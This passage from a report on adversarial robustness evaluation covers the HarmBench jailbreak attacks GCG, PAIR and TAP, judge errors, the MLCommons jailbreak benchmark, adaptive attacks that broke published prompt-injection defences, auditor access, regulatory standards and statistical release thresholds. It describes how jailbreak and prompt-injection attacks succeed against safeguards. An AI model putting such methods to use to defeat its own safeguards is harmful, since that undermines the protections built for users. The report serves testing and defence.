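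The Nova Lite result looks like a fault in the test. An attacker with several turns can stop after the first, so the best multi-turn attack should succeed at least as often as the best single prompt. The multi-turn tests probably left out some single prompts that worked. A platform should run both kinds of attack and count the model as broken if either succeeds.

### HarmBench's three attackers

HarmBench has 510 harmful behaviours that a model should refuse, 110 of which involve images. Mazeika and colleagues tested 33 models with 18 attacks and defined the attack success rate for one behaviour as

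ASR = (1/N) Σ c(f_T(x_i), y)

Here y is the behaviour, x_1 to x_N are the prompts that the attack generates, and f_T(x_i) is the model's reply, cut off after T tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The judge c outputs 1 if the reply carries out the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The formula resembles the one for robust accuracy, except that it uses a judge where robust accuracy compares the output with a correct label, and it counts the model's failures instead of its successes.

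Testers need to set the length of a model's replies, T, in advance. Under an older method of judging replies, varying this length changed the attack success rate by up to 30%, so HarmBench sets T at 512 tokens for every model.

The benchmark covers all three kinds of access. GCG is a white-box attack that uses gradients to choose text to add to a request. PAIR and TAP are query attacks in which a second language model revises the prompt after each reply. GCG-T and TAP-T are transfer versions of GCG and TAP. The table gives average success rates on the 400 text behaviours. The last column is recalculated from the published results using only the 19 models on which GCG ran.

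| Attack | Attacker | Published average | Models in that average | Average on the same 19 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | White-box | 54.3% | 19 | 54.3% |
| TAP | Query | 45.2% | 29 | 51.2% |
| PAIR | Query | 40.7% | 29 | 45.7% |
| TAP-T | Transfer, built on GPT-4 | 48.3% | 29 | 53.6% |
| GCG-T | Transfer, built on four open models | 38.8% | 29 | 45.5% |

In the published averages, white-box GCG leads TAP-T by six points. Most of that lead arises because GCG's average excludes closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude, several of which were hard to break. Nobody outside the companies could run GCG on those models. On the 19 models tested with both methods, the lead is 0.7 points. Simply asking for the harmful content worked about 29% of the time on those 19 models, so much of each method's average reflects weak refusals rather than the attack.

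TAP, a black-box attack, succeeded more often than GCG, a white-box attack, on five of the 19 models, although white-box attacks should do at least as well as black-box ones. The gap was largest on a model that Mazeika and colleagues had defended with R2D2, a form of adversarial training based on GCG attacks. The table compares this model with Zephyr, an undefended model of the same size and origin.

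| Attack | Zephyr | Model trained with R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG (white-box) | 69.5% | 5.5% |
| TAP (query) | 66.5% | 60.8% |
| TAP-T (transfer) | 69.3% | 54.3% |

TAP's result means the true white-box success rate is at least 60.8%. The 5.5% figure measures mainly resistance to GCG. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that R2D2 helped less against attacks unlike the one used in training, and suggest training against several kinds. A platform that reported "white-box: 5.5%" without naming the attack would badly mislead a buyer.

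White-box attacks do worse on text than on images because words are discrete. An attacker can raise a pixel value by 1/255 and see a slightly larger error, but can't change the word "cat" by a small amount. The gradient is only a rough guide to which word to try, so the attacker still has to test many candidates. GCG, one such attack, took about 20 minutes to produce one prompt for a model with 7 billion parameters.

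Another problem with HarmBench's comparison between companies is that the services for Claude and Gemini included filters that outsiders couldn't switch off, while the OpenAI models had none as far as Mazeika and colleagues knew. TAP succeeded 2.0% of the time on Claude 2 with its filter and 43.0% of the time on one version of GPT-4, apparently without one.

These rates are out of date because the models are from 2023 and early 2024, but two findings may hold for longer. First, models with 70 billion parameters were no harder to break than models with 7 billion in the same family, while some families were much harder to break than others, which suggests that training matters more than size. Second, models refused less often when a request came with background material. Without an attack, they complied with 46.2% of these requests and 23.9% of plain ones. This is worrying because answers to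 requests with background material are harder to find elsewhere. In a small test, one of the researchers searched Google and found answers to about half of the requests from two older benchmarks but to none of the HarmBench requests with background material.

### When the judge is wrong

HarmBench produces too many replies for people to read them all, so it uses another language model to judge most behaviours. This judge agreed with human labels on 93.2% of a set of 600 replies, compared with 64% to 88% for five earlier judges.

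One of the earlier judges searched for standard refusal phrases and counted any reply without them as a successful attack. When Mazeika and colleagues gave it random harmless paragraphs, it classified only 28.2% correctly. Other judges missed successful attacks in which the reply began with a refusal but then gave the harmful content.

To see how such errors change a score, let p be the true attack success rate, a the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and b the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The measured rate is

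m = a × p + b × (1 − p)

The table assumes that each judge is equally accurate on successes and failures.

| True success rate | Measured by a judge that is 93% accurate | Measured by a judge that is 67% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.0% | 33.0% |
| 10% | 15.6% | 36.4% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 90% | 84.4% | 63.6% |

A poor judge pushes every score towards the middle, which makes good models look worse and bad models look better. The relative effect is largest for the safest models. If two models have true attack success rates of 1% and 2%, they score 7.9% and 8.7% with the better judge, so a twofold difference almost disappears.

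A tester who knows a and b can correct the measured rate m with p = (m − b) / (a − b). If m is 15.6%, this gives (0.156 − 0.07) / 0.86, or 10%. But people have to measure a and b by checking replies of the kind the test produced, because a judge that is accurate on ordinary chat may do much worse on replies to an unusual attack.

An attacker's program that uses the judge to choose which prompts to keep will keep some that merely fool the judge. HarmBench therefore supplies a second judge for developing attacks and reserves the first for scoring. They made 51 and 41 errors respectively on the 600 replies, and 26 of those errors were shared. Mazeika and colleagues take this as evidence that the judges are different enough, but the overlap is much larger than the three or four shared errors expected from two unrelated judges with those error counts.

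HarmBench also counts an attack as successful if the model clearly tried to do what the attacker asked, even if the result doesn't work, as with broken malware. Separating willingness from skill is sensible for testing refusals, but it means that the success rate doesn't measure how much harm the replies could do.

In some prompt-injection tests, software can check whether the attack succeeded. For example, it can check whether the model deleted a file or sent a message as the attacker intended.

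### The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark

MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, tests how much worse a model behaves under attack than in normal use. Its benchmark, AILuminate Jailbreak v0.5, first measures the share of replies that don't break the safety rules when users send harmful requests in the ordinary way. It then applies jailbreaks and measures the share again, with the same judges and the same five grades. MLCommons calls the difference the resilience gap:

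gap = safe replies without attack − safe replies under attack

The benchmark covers text prompts and prompts that combine text with an image. MLCommons presents the results in a grid, with types of harm as rows and types of attack as columns, so a developer can see whether a model fails on one type of harm or against one type of attack.

All 39 models that MLCommons tested scored worse under attack than they did without one. In the text results, *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* lists three systems with a safety grade of "Very Good", meaning somewhat better than a reference system, and none with "Excellent". MLCommons removed the systems' names, so a buyer can't look up a particular product. MLCommons describes v0.5 as a draft release.

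That all 39 models did worse is not surprising, because a jailbreak becomes well known by working on something. The size of each model's gap is more useful, but it can mislead when it appears alone. These two models are invented:

| Model | Safe replies without attack | Safe replies under attack | Resilience gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 78% | 20 points |
| B | 70% | 62% | 8 points |

Model B has the smaller gap but is worse in both conditions. A developer could shrink the gap by making the model less safe in ordinary use. A buyer should look first at the rate under attack, then use the gap to see how much of the problem comes from jailbreaks.

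The attacks are publicly known and prepared in advance, so this testing is closest to a transfer test. It gives a fair idea of what a casual user could do with a prompt copied from a forum. It can't measure resistance to someone who studies the model and changes the attack when it fails. Developers can also train their models on the same public prompts.

### One attempt and a hundred attempts

Most of these scores describe the chance that one prompt works. An attacker usually cares whether any of them does. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

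1 − (1 − p)^k

| Success rate per attempt | Within 10 attempts | Within 100 attempts | Within 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | almost 100% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% | almost 100% |

A developer could report an attack success rate of 1% and an outside tester 63% for the same model, and both could be right if the developer measures success per attempt and the tester measures success within 100 attempts. A short test also leaves the rate uncertain. If all 100 of a tester's attempts fail, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% per attempt, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker with 100 tries would succeed at least once about 95% of the time.

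Real attempts aren't independent, so estimates that assume independence can be too high or too low. One reason is that some requests get through much more easily than others. Suppose a test uses 100 harmful requests and the average success rate is 1% per attempt.

| How the successes are spread | Average per attempt | Requests broken within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Every request has a 1% chance | 1% | About 63 |
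| Ten requests have a 10% chance, the rest none | 1% | About 10 |
| One request always works, the rest never do | 1% | 1 |

When successes are concentrated this way, the formula greatly overestimates how many requests the model will comply with. Repeating the same prompt may also achieve nothing. HarmBench has each model always choose its most likely next token, so the same prompt should always get the same reply. Online services usually add some randomness, so a second try may succeed where the first failed.

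An attacker who sees why one prompt failed can write a better one, so the chance of success per attempt can rise from 1% to 10% or more over a session. A formula that assumes a constant chance then gives too low a figure. The service may also suspend an account after several suspicious prompts. A score for single attempts reflects neither effect, so a platform has to measure success within 10 or 100 attempts directly, with an attacker that uses the earlier replies.

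Judge errors also build up over repeated attempts. If no attack succeeds but the judge wrongly reports a success on 1% of replies, it has about a 63% chance of reporting at least one success over 100 attempts, assuming its errors are independent. People should therefore check the reported success in each series before it counts.

The number of attempts is one of three details that a reader needs from a system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model and its safety tests. The others are the type of attack and whether the safeguards around the model, such as filters, were on. Here is an invented model under one prompt-injection attack:

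| Safeguards | Success on one attempt | Success within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 4% | 55% |
| On | 0.5% | 18% |

All four figures apply to the same product, and the largest is 110 times the smallest. The results with safeguards on are closer to what customers of the online service will experience, while those with safeguards off matter more if the weights are public or might leak.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

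Many defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, like many earlier image defences, have failed against attacks designed specifically for them, known as adaptive attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025), by a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, although most had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

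The original tests usually used a fixed list of known attack prompts or a standard automated attack not tailored to the defence. Nasr and colleagues instead used a loop in which the attacker proposes a prompt, scores the result and revises the prompt. Programs ran some versions of the loop, using gradients, reinforcement learning or evolutionary search, and people ran others.

| Kind of defence | Examples | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
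|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% for both |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign, Circuit Breakers | 96% and 100% |
| A separate filter | PromptGuard, PIGuard | Above 90% and 71% |
| A hidden check that the attacker doesn't know about | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Fixed attacks had succeeded far less often. The prompts supplied with a standard benchmark had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the first pair of defences, and the reported rate against MetaSecAlign was 2%. Telling the attacker how MELON worked raised the success rate by 19 percentage points, which shows how much the threat model matters.

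The success rates can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's own test set-up and chose the attack they thought most likely to work. PIGuard's 71% may therefore partly reflect the attack. They also gave the attackers plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken rather than how much it would cost. A defence that raises the price of an attack from $58 to $14,000 could fail their test and still be worth having. Nasr and colleagues partly accept this point for filters, which they call limited but useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers.

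More than 500 people competed to break the defences. On a subset of cases that both attempted, the automated search succeeded in 69% and the participants, as a group, succeeded in all of them. A case counted as broken if any participant succeeded, so the group's figure resembles a success rate over many attempts and doesn't mean that a typical participant did better than the search. It is still the more relevant figure for a public chatbot, which many people can also try to break.

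Against image classifiers, programs that follow the gradient find attacks that no person would. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on language models still unreliable and recommend methods that work directly on text. They also advise developers to give people full details of how a defence works and let them try to break it. An inspection platform for language models therefore needs human testers, at least for now. A low attack success rate on fixed prompts shows only that the model resists those prompts.

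### How much access auditors need

Outside auditors can run these tests only if they have enough access to the model. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need to do more than send prompts and read replies. As far as they knew in January 2024, outside auditors of the leading closed models had been given little more access than that.

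| Access | What the auditor gets | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Replies to chosen prompts | Query and transfer attacks |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as word probabilities | Attacks guided by those probabilities |
| White-box | Weights, gradients and internal activity | Gradient attacks, further training and study of the model's internals |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results | Checks on how the developer built and tested the model |

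Testing a finite number of prompts can reveal failures but can't prove that there are none. A black-box auditor also can't separate the model's behavior from the effects of its filters, as happened when HarmBench tested Claude. A developer who knows the test prompts can train the model to handle them without fixing the underlying fault.

Casper and colleagues also argue that white-box attacks are stronger and more efficient. This is well established for images but much less so for text, given GCG's narrow lead in HarmBench and Nasr's results. They acknowledge that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive and that prompts written by people are among the most effective, but they reply that white-box attacks find different failures, such as strings of apparent gibberish that no person would think to type.

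Auditors need more than prompt access to test whether further training can remove a model's safeguards. Several studies found that training on a small number of harmful examples could undo most of a model's safety training. Anyone who downloads the weights can do this, as can customers of a service that lets them fine-tune the model. Auditors with deeper access can also attack the model's internal activations directly instead of searching for a prompt. A model that withstands this is probably robust to adversarial prompts as well, but a failure is harder to interpret because there may be no prompt that produces the same internal state.

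Developers object that access could lead to leaks of the weights or trade secrets. Leaked weights could also harm the public, because whoever obtained them could remove the safeguards. Some companies also question the benefit of access. Casper and colleagues cite a 2021 submission in which Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code. They call the claim unsubstantiated. The claim also concerns source code, while most of the disputed tests need the weights.

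They propose three kinds of safeguard:

- **Technical:** the auditor sends a test to the developer's servers, which run it on the real weights and return only the result. The auditor could first develop the test on a mock model.
- **Physical:** the auditor works in a secure room at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends inspectors to nuclear sites, and employs more than 300 of them.
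- **Legal:** contracts and professional rules punish leaks and conflicts of interest, as they do for financial auditors.

The technical option is the most convenient but the least developed. Some results would let an auditor reconstruct part of the weights, so someone has to decide which requests are safe. Casper and colleagues want a process for settling disputes about these decisions. They add that a developer's own staff may be a bigger risk than auditors, because competitors regularly hire those staff.

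Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, agree that auditors need more than black-box access but are less optimistic about secure rooms. They would prefer on-site audits but consider them unfeasible at present, which leaves remote access. Remote access exposes the model to theft and tampering, including by states, so they recommend combining contracts with protected hardware that keeps data private while a test runs. They also want national bodies to accredit the auditors, and would start with the most advanced models and the highest-risk uses.

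## Turning robustness scores into release requirements

To judge whether a model that scored 41%, 48% and 60% in three tests is good enough to release, someone must have chosen a threshold before the tests and decided what happens if the model misses it. Laws and standards could supply the threshold, but the ones that come closest leave most of the choice to the developer.

### What the law and the standards ask for

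Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices. Its fifth paragraph requires developers to take measures, where appropriate, to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" adversarial examples. The article does not prescribe a test or set a numerical threshold. It calls for the Commission to encourage benchmarks and requires developers to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also give the level of robustness and cybersecurity against which the developer tested the system.

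The Act uses "robustness" more narrowly than machine-learning researchers do. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) separates adversarial robustness from non-adversarial robustness, which often concerns shifts in the data. Article 15 covers errors and faults in its fourth paragraph and attacks in its fifth, under cybersecurity. Testing a model only on fog and blur therefore does not address the fifth paragraph.

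According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), these duties take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit and biometrics, and on 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. Lawmakers postponed them partly because the technical standards were late, but the new dates won't move if the standards are late again. Systems already on the market by then come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, though a separate rule covers systems meant for public authorities.

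A harmonised standard is one that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. A developer who follows it is presumed to have met the matching part of the law. The first harmonised standard for the AI Act, EN 18286:2026, covers quality management under Article 17 (Arthur Cox, *Horizon Scanner*, 2026), so it doesn't help with Article 15.

The standard that matters most for adversarial tests is still a draft. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), from the European standards bodies, has sections on adversarial testing, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, and acceptance criteria. It is meant to provide "objective criteria" for judging whether a measure is adequate. The clauses are in the paid edition, which DIN, the German standards body, sells from €149.80 (DIN, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). The free preview contains no threshold, and its contents list puts the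 acceptance criteria on the same page as four other headings, which leaves little room for detailed thresholds for different tasks.

Under the draft, developers may also replace a technique that is not reasonably attainable with another and justify it in the technical documentation. The draft's catalogue entry, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, gives 12 January 2027 as the publication date and still classes the draft as not harmonised. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman called for more openness about how such standards are written (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

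The international series ISO/IEC 24029 covers methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 gives an overview. Part 2, published in 2023, explains how to choose and apply formal methods, which prove that a network's output stays within limits for a whole range of inputs. Users of a methodology like this have to choose the range of inputs and the passing score themselves.

China's GB/T 42888-2023, in force since March 2024, is closer to what SenseTime's and Ant's platforms do. Its stated scope covers security requirements for machine-learning algorithms and services, with methods and a procedure for assessing them, but includes no particular attack or pass mark. A buyer who sees the standard cited in a tender should ask which clause the supplier tested against, and with what attack. The *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), from China's cybersecurity standards committee,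 TC260, also lists adversarial attack as a risk. Its measures for models and algorithms call for more robustness but don't specify how to measure it.

| Rule | Names adversarial attacks? | Prescribes a test? | Sets a number for them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Yes | No | No |
| European draft prEN 18282 | Yes | Has a section on adversarial testing | None in the free preview |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Not in its stated scope | Formal methods, which the user selects | No |
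| GB/T 42888-2023 | Not in its stated scope | Assessment methods for algorithm security | None in its stated scope |

### China's numbers for generated content

China has set numerical requirements for a different property, the safety of generated content. GB/T 45654-2025, published in English as the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025 and applies to public services that generate text, images, audio or video. At least 90% of a model's sampled output must be free of 31 listed risks, from inciting subversion of the state to age discrimination and breach of privacy. An appendix of reference methods adds sample sizes and limits on refusals.

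| Test | Smallest sample | Result required |
|---|---|---|
| Output that people check | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Output that software checks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The rules are well designed in some respects. The 90% requirement applies to the model's raw output, so a provider can't meet it by adding a filter afterwards. A model that refused everything would pass the second-to-last row but fail the last.

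For adversarial attacks, the standard instead requires providers to monitor inputs for signs of an attack, and the assessor checks that the monitoring documents, detection plans and logs exist. It doesn't require anyone to attack the model and count how many attacks succeed. Ant helped draft the standard, and its Yijian platform runs adversarial attacks, so a measured test would have been technically possible.

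A 90% content score can't replace a robustness score, because the test draws its questions from a prepared bank and doesn't require the questioner to revise a question after a refusal, as an adaptive attacker would. GB/T standards are also formally voluntary, although this one supports the registration of services with the authorities. The Georgetown University editors of the English translation say it is unclear how far China can enforce the stricter measures when its companies compete so hard.

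### Deriving thresholds from the deployment

Since the rules give no figure, the developer or buyer has to work one out, and it needn't be the same for all three attackers. A reasonable starting point is the loss that the owner can accept. If attackers make A attempts a year, each success costs c, and the owner will accept a yearly loss of L, then the highest tolerable attack success rate is

s = L / (A × c)

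and the robust accuracy required is

RA = clean accuracy × (1 − s)

A hypothetical online marketplace uses a classifier with 50 labels to sort sellers' photographs. A wrong label lets a seller avoid a fee or a restriction, which costs the marketplace €50 on average. The classifier's clean accuracy is 90%. The owner will accept losses of €20,000 a year from each kind of attacker.

| Attacker | Attempts a year | Loss if all succeed | Tolerable success rate | Robust accuracy required |
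|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 800 | €40,000 | 50% | 45% |
| Query | 1,200 | €60,000 | 33.3% | 60% |
| Transfer | 2,000 | €100,000 | 20% | 72% |

An attempt in the table means one photograph attacked with the full budget, so the table already accounts for repeated queries. The threshold is lowest for the strongest attacker, who has the model's weights, because few sellers will ever have them.

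If the same classifier runs in a phone app, anyone can extract the weights, so all 4,000 attempts are white-box and could cost €200,000. To keep the total loss at €60,000, the success rate can be at most 30%, which requires 63% white-box robust accuracy. The best ImageNet model on RobustBench reaches 59.68% at a budget of 4/255. A classifier with only 50 labels might do better, but the owner may well find that no available model is good enough. In that case, keeping the model on a server or having people check expensive items makes more sense than lowering the threshold.

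The weakest part of the calculation is the number of attempts, which is a guess. If query attackers make 2,400 attempts instead of 1,200, the required robust accuracy rises from 60% to 75%. The owner should calculate a high and a low estimate, and use the high one where a mistake is hard to undo. The calculation also assumes that attacks succeed as often in practice as in the test. A seller doesn't have to keep changes within ε and may crop or blur the photograph, which needs a separate test.

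Money is a poor measure when an error could injure someone, so comparing the model with whatever it replaces is easier to defend. For instance, if trained staff let through 2% of forged documents, the owner could require that the model let through no more than 2% under attack.

### A complete written requirement

The marketplace could put the following in its release policy.

| Item | Requirement |
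|---|---|
| System | The release candidate with its normal resizing and cropping, and the input filter off |
| Attacker's aim | Any wrong label |
| Attacker's access | White-box: weights and gradients. Query: labels and confidence values. Transfer: public models only, with one submission per image |
| Norm and budget | L-infinity, ε = 4/255, with pixels from 0 to 1. The tester saves altered images in 8-bit form before scoring them |
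| White-box attacks | All four AutoAttack attacks, from a named code release, on every image, and one adaptive attack by an outside tester. Images from the query and transfer tests also count |
| Query attacks | Square Attack, and RayS using labels only, from named code releases |
| Query budget | 10,000 per image for each attack, counted at the prediction function |
| Transfer attack | Momentum with random noise, shifting and resizing, for 100 steps, from a named code release |
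| Surrogates | The model's own public backbone, a convolutional network, a vision transformer and an adversarially trained network |
| Test set | 2,500 photographs from the last quarter, chosen at random with one per seller. The tester discards none and keeps them from the developers |
| Score | Worst-case robust accuracy for each kind of attacker |
| Thresholds | White-box 45%, query 60%, transfer 72%, clean accuracy 88% |
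| Confidence level | The lower end of the two-sided 95% interval must reach each threshold |
| Failure | No release. The developers may resubmit a changed model, and the tester draws new photographs |
| Expiry | After six months, or on any change to the weights, the input processing or the relevant attacks |

Most of these rows close a loophole. Without the surrogate row, a developer could run the transfer test with one badly matched surrogate. Counting queries at the prediction function matters because a software setting may limit only part of an attack, as with HopSkipJump in ART.

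The white-box row includes the images from the black-box and transfer tests because an attacker who has the model's weights can run those attacks too. The tester still applies the usual consistency checks before accepting a pass.

The filter is off because the requirement concerns the model. If the marketplace also wants credit for a filter, it needs a second version of the table that specifies how rejections count, and it needs to give the outside tester a copy of the filter.

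AutoAttack on 2,500 images is too slow to run on every build. A company that updates its model daily could run a short PGD attack on a few hundred other images each time to catch sudden drops in robustness, and keep the full test for release candidates.

### How many images a threshold needs

Suppose a model classifies 620 of 1,000 images correctly under the query attacks. Its robust accuracy is 62%, which looks like a pass against a threshold of 60%. But another 1,000 photographs would have given a slightly different score. The usual 95% interval is

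p ± 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the measured share and n is the number of images. Here the square root is 0.0153, so the interval runs from about 59% to 65%. The lower end is below 60%, and the model fails. With 1,000 images, it would have needed 630 correct answers.

The number of images needed depends on how far the model is above the threshold.

| Measured robust accuracy | Images needed for the lower end to reach 60% |
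|---|---|
| 61% | About 9,140 |
| 62% | About 2,260 |
| 65% | About 350 |
| 70% | About 80 |

A developer whose model scores 62% can therefore either test more images or improve the model. Testing more images isn't guaranteed to work. If the model's long-run score is exactly 62%, it will score below 62% on a 2,260-image test about half the time, and fail. Such a model needs a test of about 4,600 images to have an 80% chance of passing.

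The requirement has to specify whether the interval is one-sided or two-sided. Since only the lower end matters, some testers would replace 1.96 with 1.645, which allows a 5% chance of error on that side alone. The lower end for 620 out of 1,000 then rises to 59.5%, which still fails, but about 1,590 images would be enough instead of 2,260.

These are the marketplace's pass marks with 2,500 photographs.

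| Test | Threshold | Correct answers needed | As a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 45% | 1,174 | 47.0% |
| Query | 60% | 1,548 | 61.9% |
| Transfer | 72% | 1,844 | 73.8% |
| Clean accuracy | 88% | 2,231 | 89.2% |

The model has to pass all four tests, so adding tests raises the chance of an undeserved failure but not of an undeserved pass. Using plenty of images reduces the risk of an undeserved failure. The running time is manageable for a model of this size, since each query attack makes at most 25 million queries, which take about seven hours at 1,000 predictions a second.

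China's content standard requires a measured rate of 90% acceptable answers and doesn't specify a confidence interval. A service with 900 acceptable answers out of 1,000 passes, although its confidence interval runs from 88.1% to 91.9%. Omitting the interval makes the standard simpler to administer, but a service whose true rate is just under 90% has nearly an even chance of passing.

The formula assumes that the images are independent. If the marketplace took ten similar photographs from each of 250 sellers, the model would tend to get all ten right or all ten wrong. With a correlation of 0.3 within each seller's photographs, 2,500 images would carry about as much information as 676 independent ones. The requirement therefore allows only one photograph per seller.

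The interval also accounts only for variation in which images were sampled, not for the possibility of a better attack. If its lower end is 60%, the model would probably score at least 60% on other images against the same attacks, but a new attack could still reduce its score to 20%.

### Picking the best of many versions

Developers usually train more than one version of a model. Suppose they train 20, each with a true robust accuracy of 58%, and test them all on the same 1,000 images. Chance alone would typically move each score by about 1.6 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 60.9% on average, and there would be nearly a 90% chance of at least one reaching 60%. The developers would then submit the highest-scoring version, even though it was no more robust than the others.

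In practice, versions of one model tend to fail on the same images, so the effect is smaller. Requiring the lower end of the interval to reach 60% also helps a lot. A version would then need 630 correct answers, and the chance that any of the 20 gets that many is about 1.5%. With 200 versions, which an automated search can easily produce, the chance rises to about 14%.

The European draft rightly adopts the AI Act's distinction between validation data, which developers use to tune a system, and testing data, which provide an independent evaluation before release. Once developers have used a test set to pick a version, it has become validation data. They should choose the version on one set of images and have the tester score only that version on another. In the example, the lucky version would most likely fall back to about 58% on the second test.

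Resubmissions cause the same problem more slowly. A developer who sees only "pass" or "fail" still learns something from each attempt, and making 20 attempts on one hidden test set amounts to choosing the best of 20. Using new photographs for each attempt keeps the developer from adapting to particular images, but each attempt is still another chance to pass by luck. The policy could therefore limit the number of attempts or require a higher confidence level after each failure.

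### Tuning to the attacks

Testing on new images doesn't help if the developers have tuned the model to the attacks used in the test. R2D2 and MeanSparse were both less robust to other attacks than their results on familiar ones suggested. A release threshold gives developers more reason to tune this way, because a product launch depends on the score.

China's content standard suggests that developers build a bank of risky questions, use it to improve the model and then retest. This is good engineering, but if the release test draws on the same bank, a high score may only mean that the model has learned those questions. The standard's appendix calls for updating the test bank at least monthly, which limits the problem without removing it.

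The best remedy is to hold back some attacks as well as the images. The tester publishes the norm, ε, the query budget and most of the attacks, but keeps one or two attacks secret until the result is final. Developers may object that they can't prepare for a secret test, but the test is meant to be one they can't prepare for, since real attackers won't announce their methods either. Developers may also object that they can't check that the test was fair. The tester can address this by publishing a cryptographic hash of the attack code beforehand and the code itself afterwards, so that anyone can confirm that the code didn't change.

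After two or three releases, developers will know or guess the held-out attacks, and the tester will need new ones. The adaptive attack in the marketplace's requirement costs more because an expert has to study each model, but it doesn't become outdated in the same way.

### The price in clean accuracy

Meeting a robustness threshold can also lower clean accuracy. Suppose hardening the marketplace's classifier reduces clean accuracy from 95% to 90%. On a million non-adversarial photographs a year, that makes 50,000 more mistakes, which cost €50,000 to correct at €1 each. If the hardening cuts annual losses from attacks from €200,000 to €60,000, it saves €140,000 and is worthwhile. With ten million non-adversarial photographs and the same savings, the extra mistakes cost €500,000, and the marketplace would do better to leave the model unchanged and spend the money on catching attackers.

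The owner should do this calculation before setting the thresholds, and the requirement should include a minimum clean accuracy. The minimum matters most when the threshold is an attack success rate. A classifier that labels every photograph "shoe" has an attack success rate of 0%, because no change to the image alters its answer. China's 5% limit on refusing legitimate questions similarly guards against a model passing safety tests by refusing everything.

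### Thresholds that move

When a model scores 58% against a 60% requirement a week before launch, lowering the threshold to 55% is much easier than retraining. A team might also weaken the test, which is less visible, by reducing ε from 4/255 to 3/255, cutting the query budget to 1,000 or dropping the surrogate whose transfer attacks lowered the score most, and still report that the model met the 60% requirement.

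A company's first threshold will be partly guesswork, and a threshold that nobody can change will eventually block a useful product for no good reason. The European draft's allowance for alternative measures is sensible for that reason, but it also gives companies an obvious way around a failed test.

The most practical safeguard is to record the whole requirement, with a date, before anyone sees a score. SenseTime's review process at least follows this order, setting requirements for control measures at the start of a project. Someone outside the product team should sign any later change, and the report should give the result under both the old and new thresholds. A buyer can judge the decision if the report says "58%, against a threshold changed from 60% to 55% on 3 March", but not if it only says "passed".

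### Scores that expire

A robustness score gets less reliable with age, even if the model doesn't change. The score for the defence by Xiao and colleagues, for instance, fell from a published 52.4% to 7.40% as attacks improved. If a company had required 50% for release, that model would have passed at first but no longer met the requirement within a year or so.

The existing rules partly recognise that robustness scores go out of date. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, and the testing section of the European draft has a heading for lifecycle triggers. China's standard calls for another internal safety assessment after an important update. A company can easily notice a change to its model, but it may miss a better attack if nobody there reads the paper describing it, so a fixed expiry date for the score is a useful backstop.

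The tester can keep every altered image that fooled an earlier version of the model and run the set on each new version within minutes. This catches old weaknesses that have come back. Passing this test proves little, because the images were built for a different model.

The policy also has to cover what happens when a released model fails a retest. Withdrawing it at once may do more harm than the attacks would. The marketplace could instead return labels without confidence values, allow fewer uploads per account, send expensive items to human reviewers, and set a deadline for replacing the model with a better one.

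### Certified robustness

All of these remedies address the fact that an attack can only give an upper bound on robust accuracy. Certified robustness gives a lower bound, because for each certified image a mathematical proof shows that no change within the budget can alter the answer, so no future attack within that budget can succeed.

The method that works best on large images is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter set out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The system makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ, the top label has a probability of at least p_A, and every other label has at most p_B. Then the answer can't change for any alteration with an L2 size smaller than

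R = (σ/2) × [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and it turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. If p_B is 1 − p_A, the formula becomes R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or 0.64. A small change to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies around it only slightly, so the change can't move many of them to another label.

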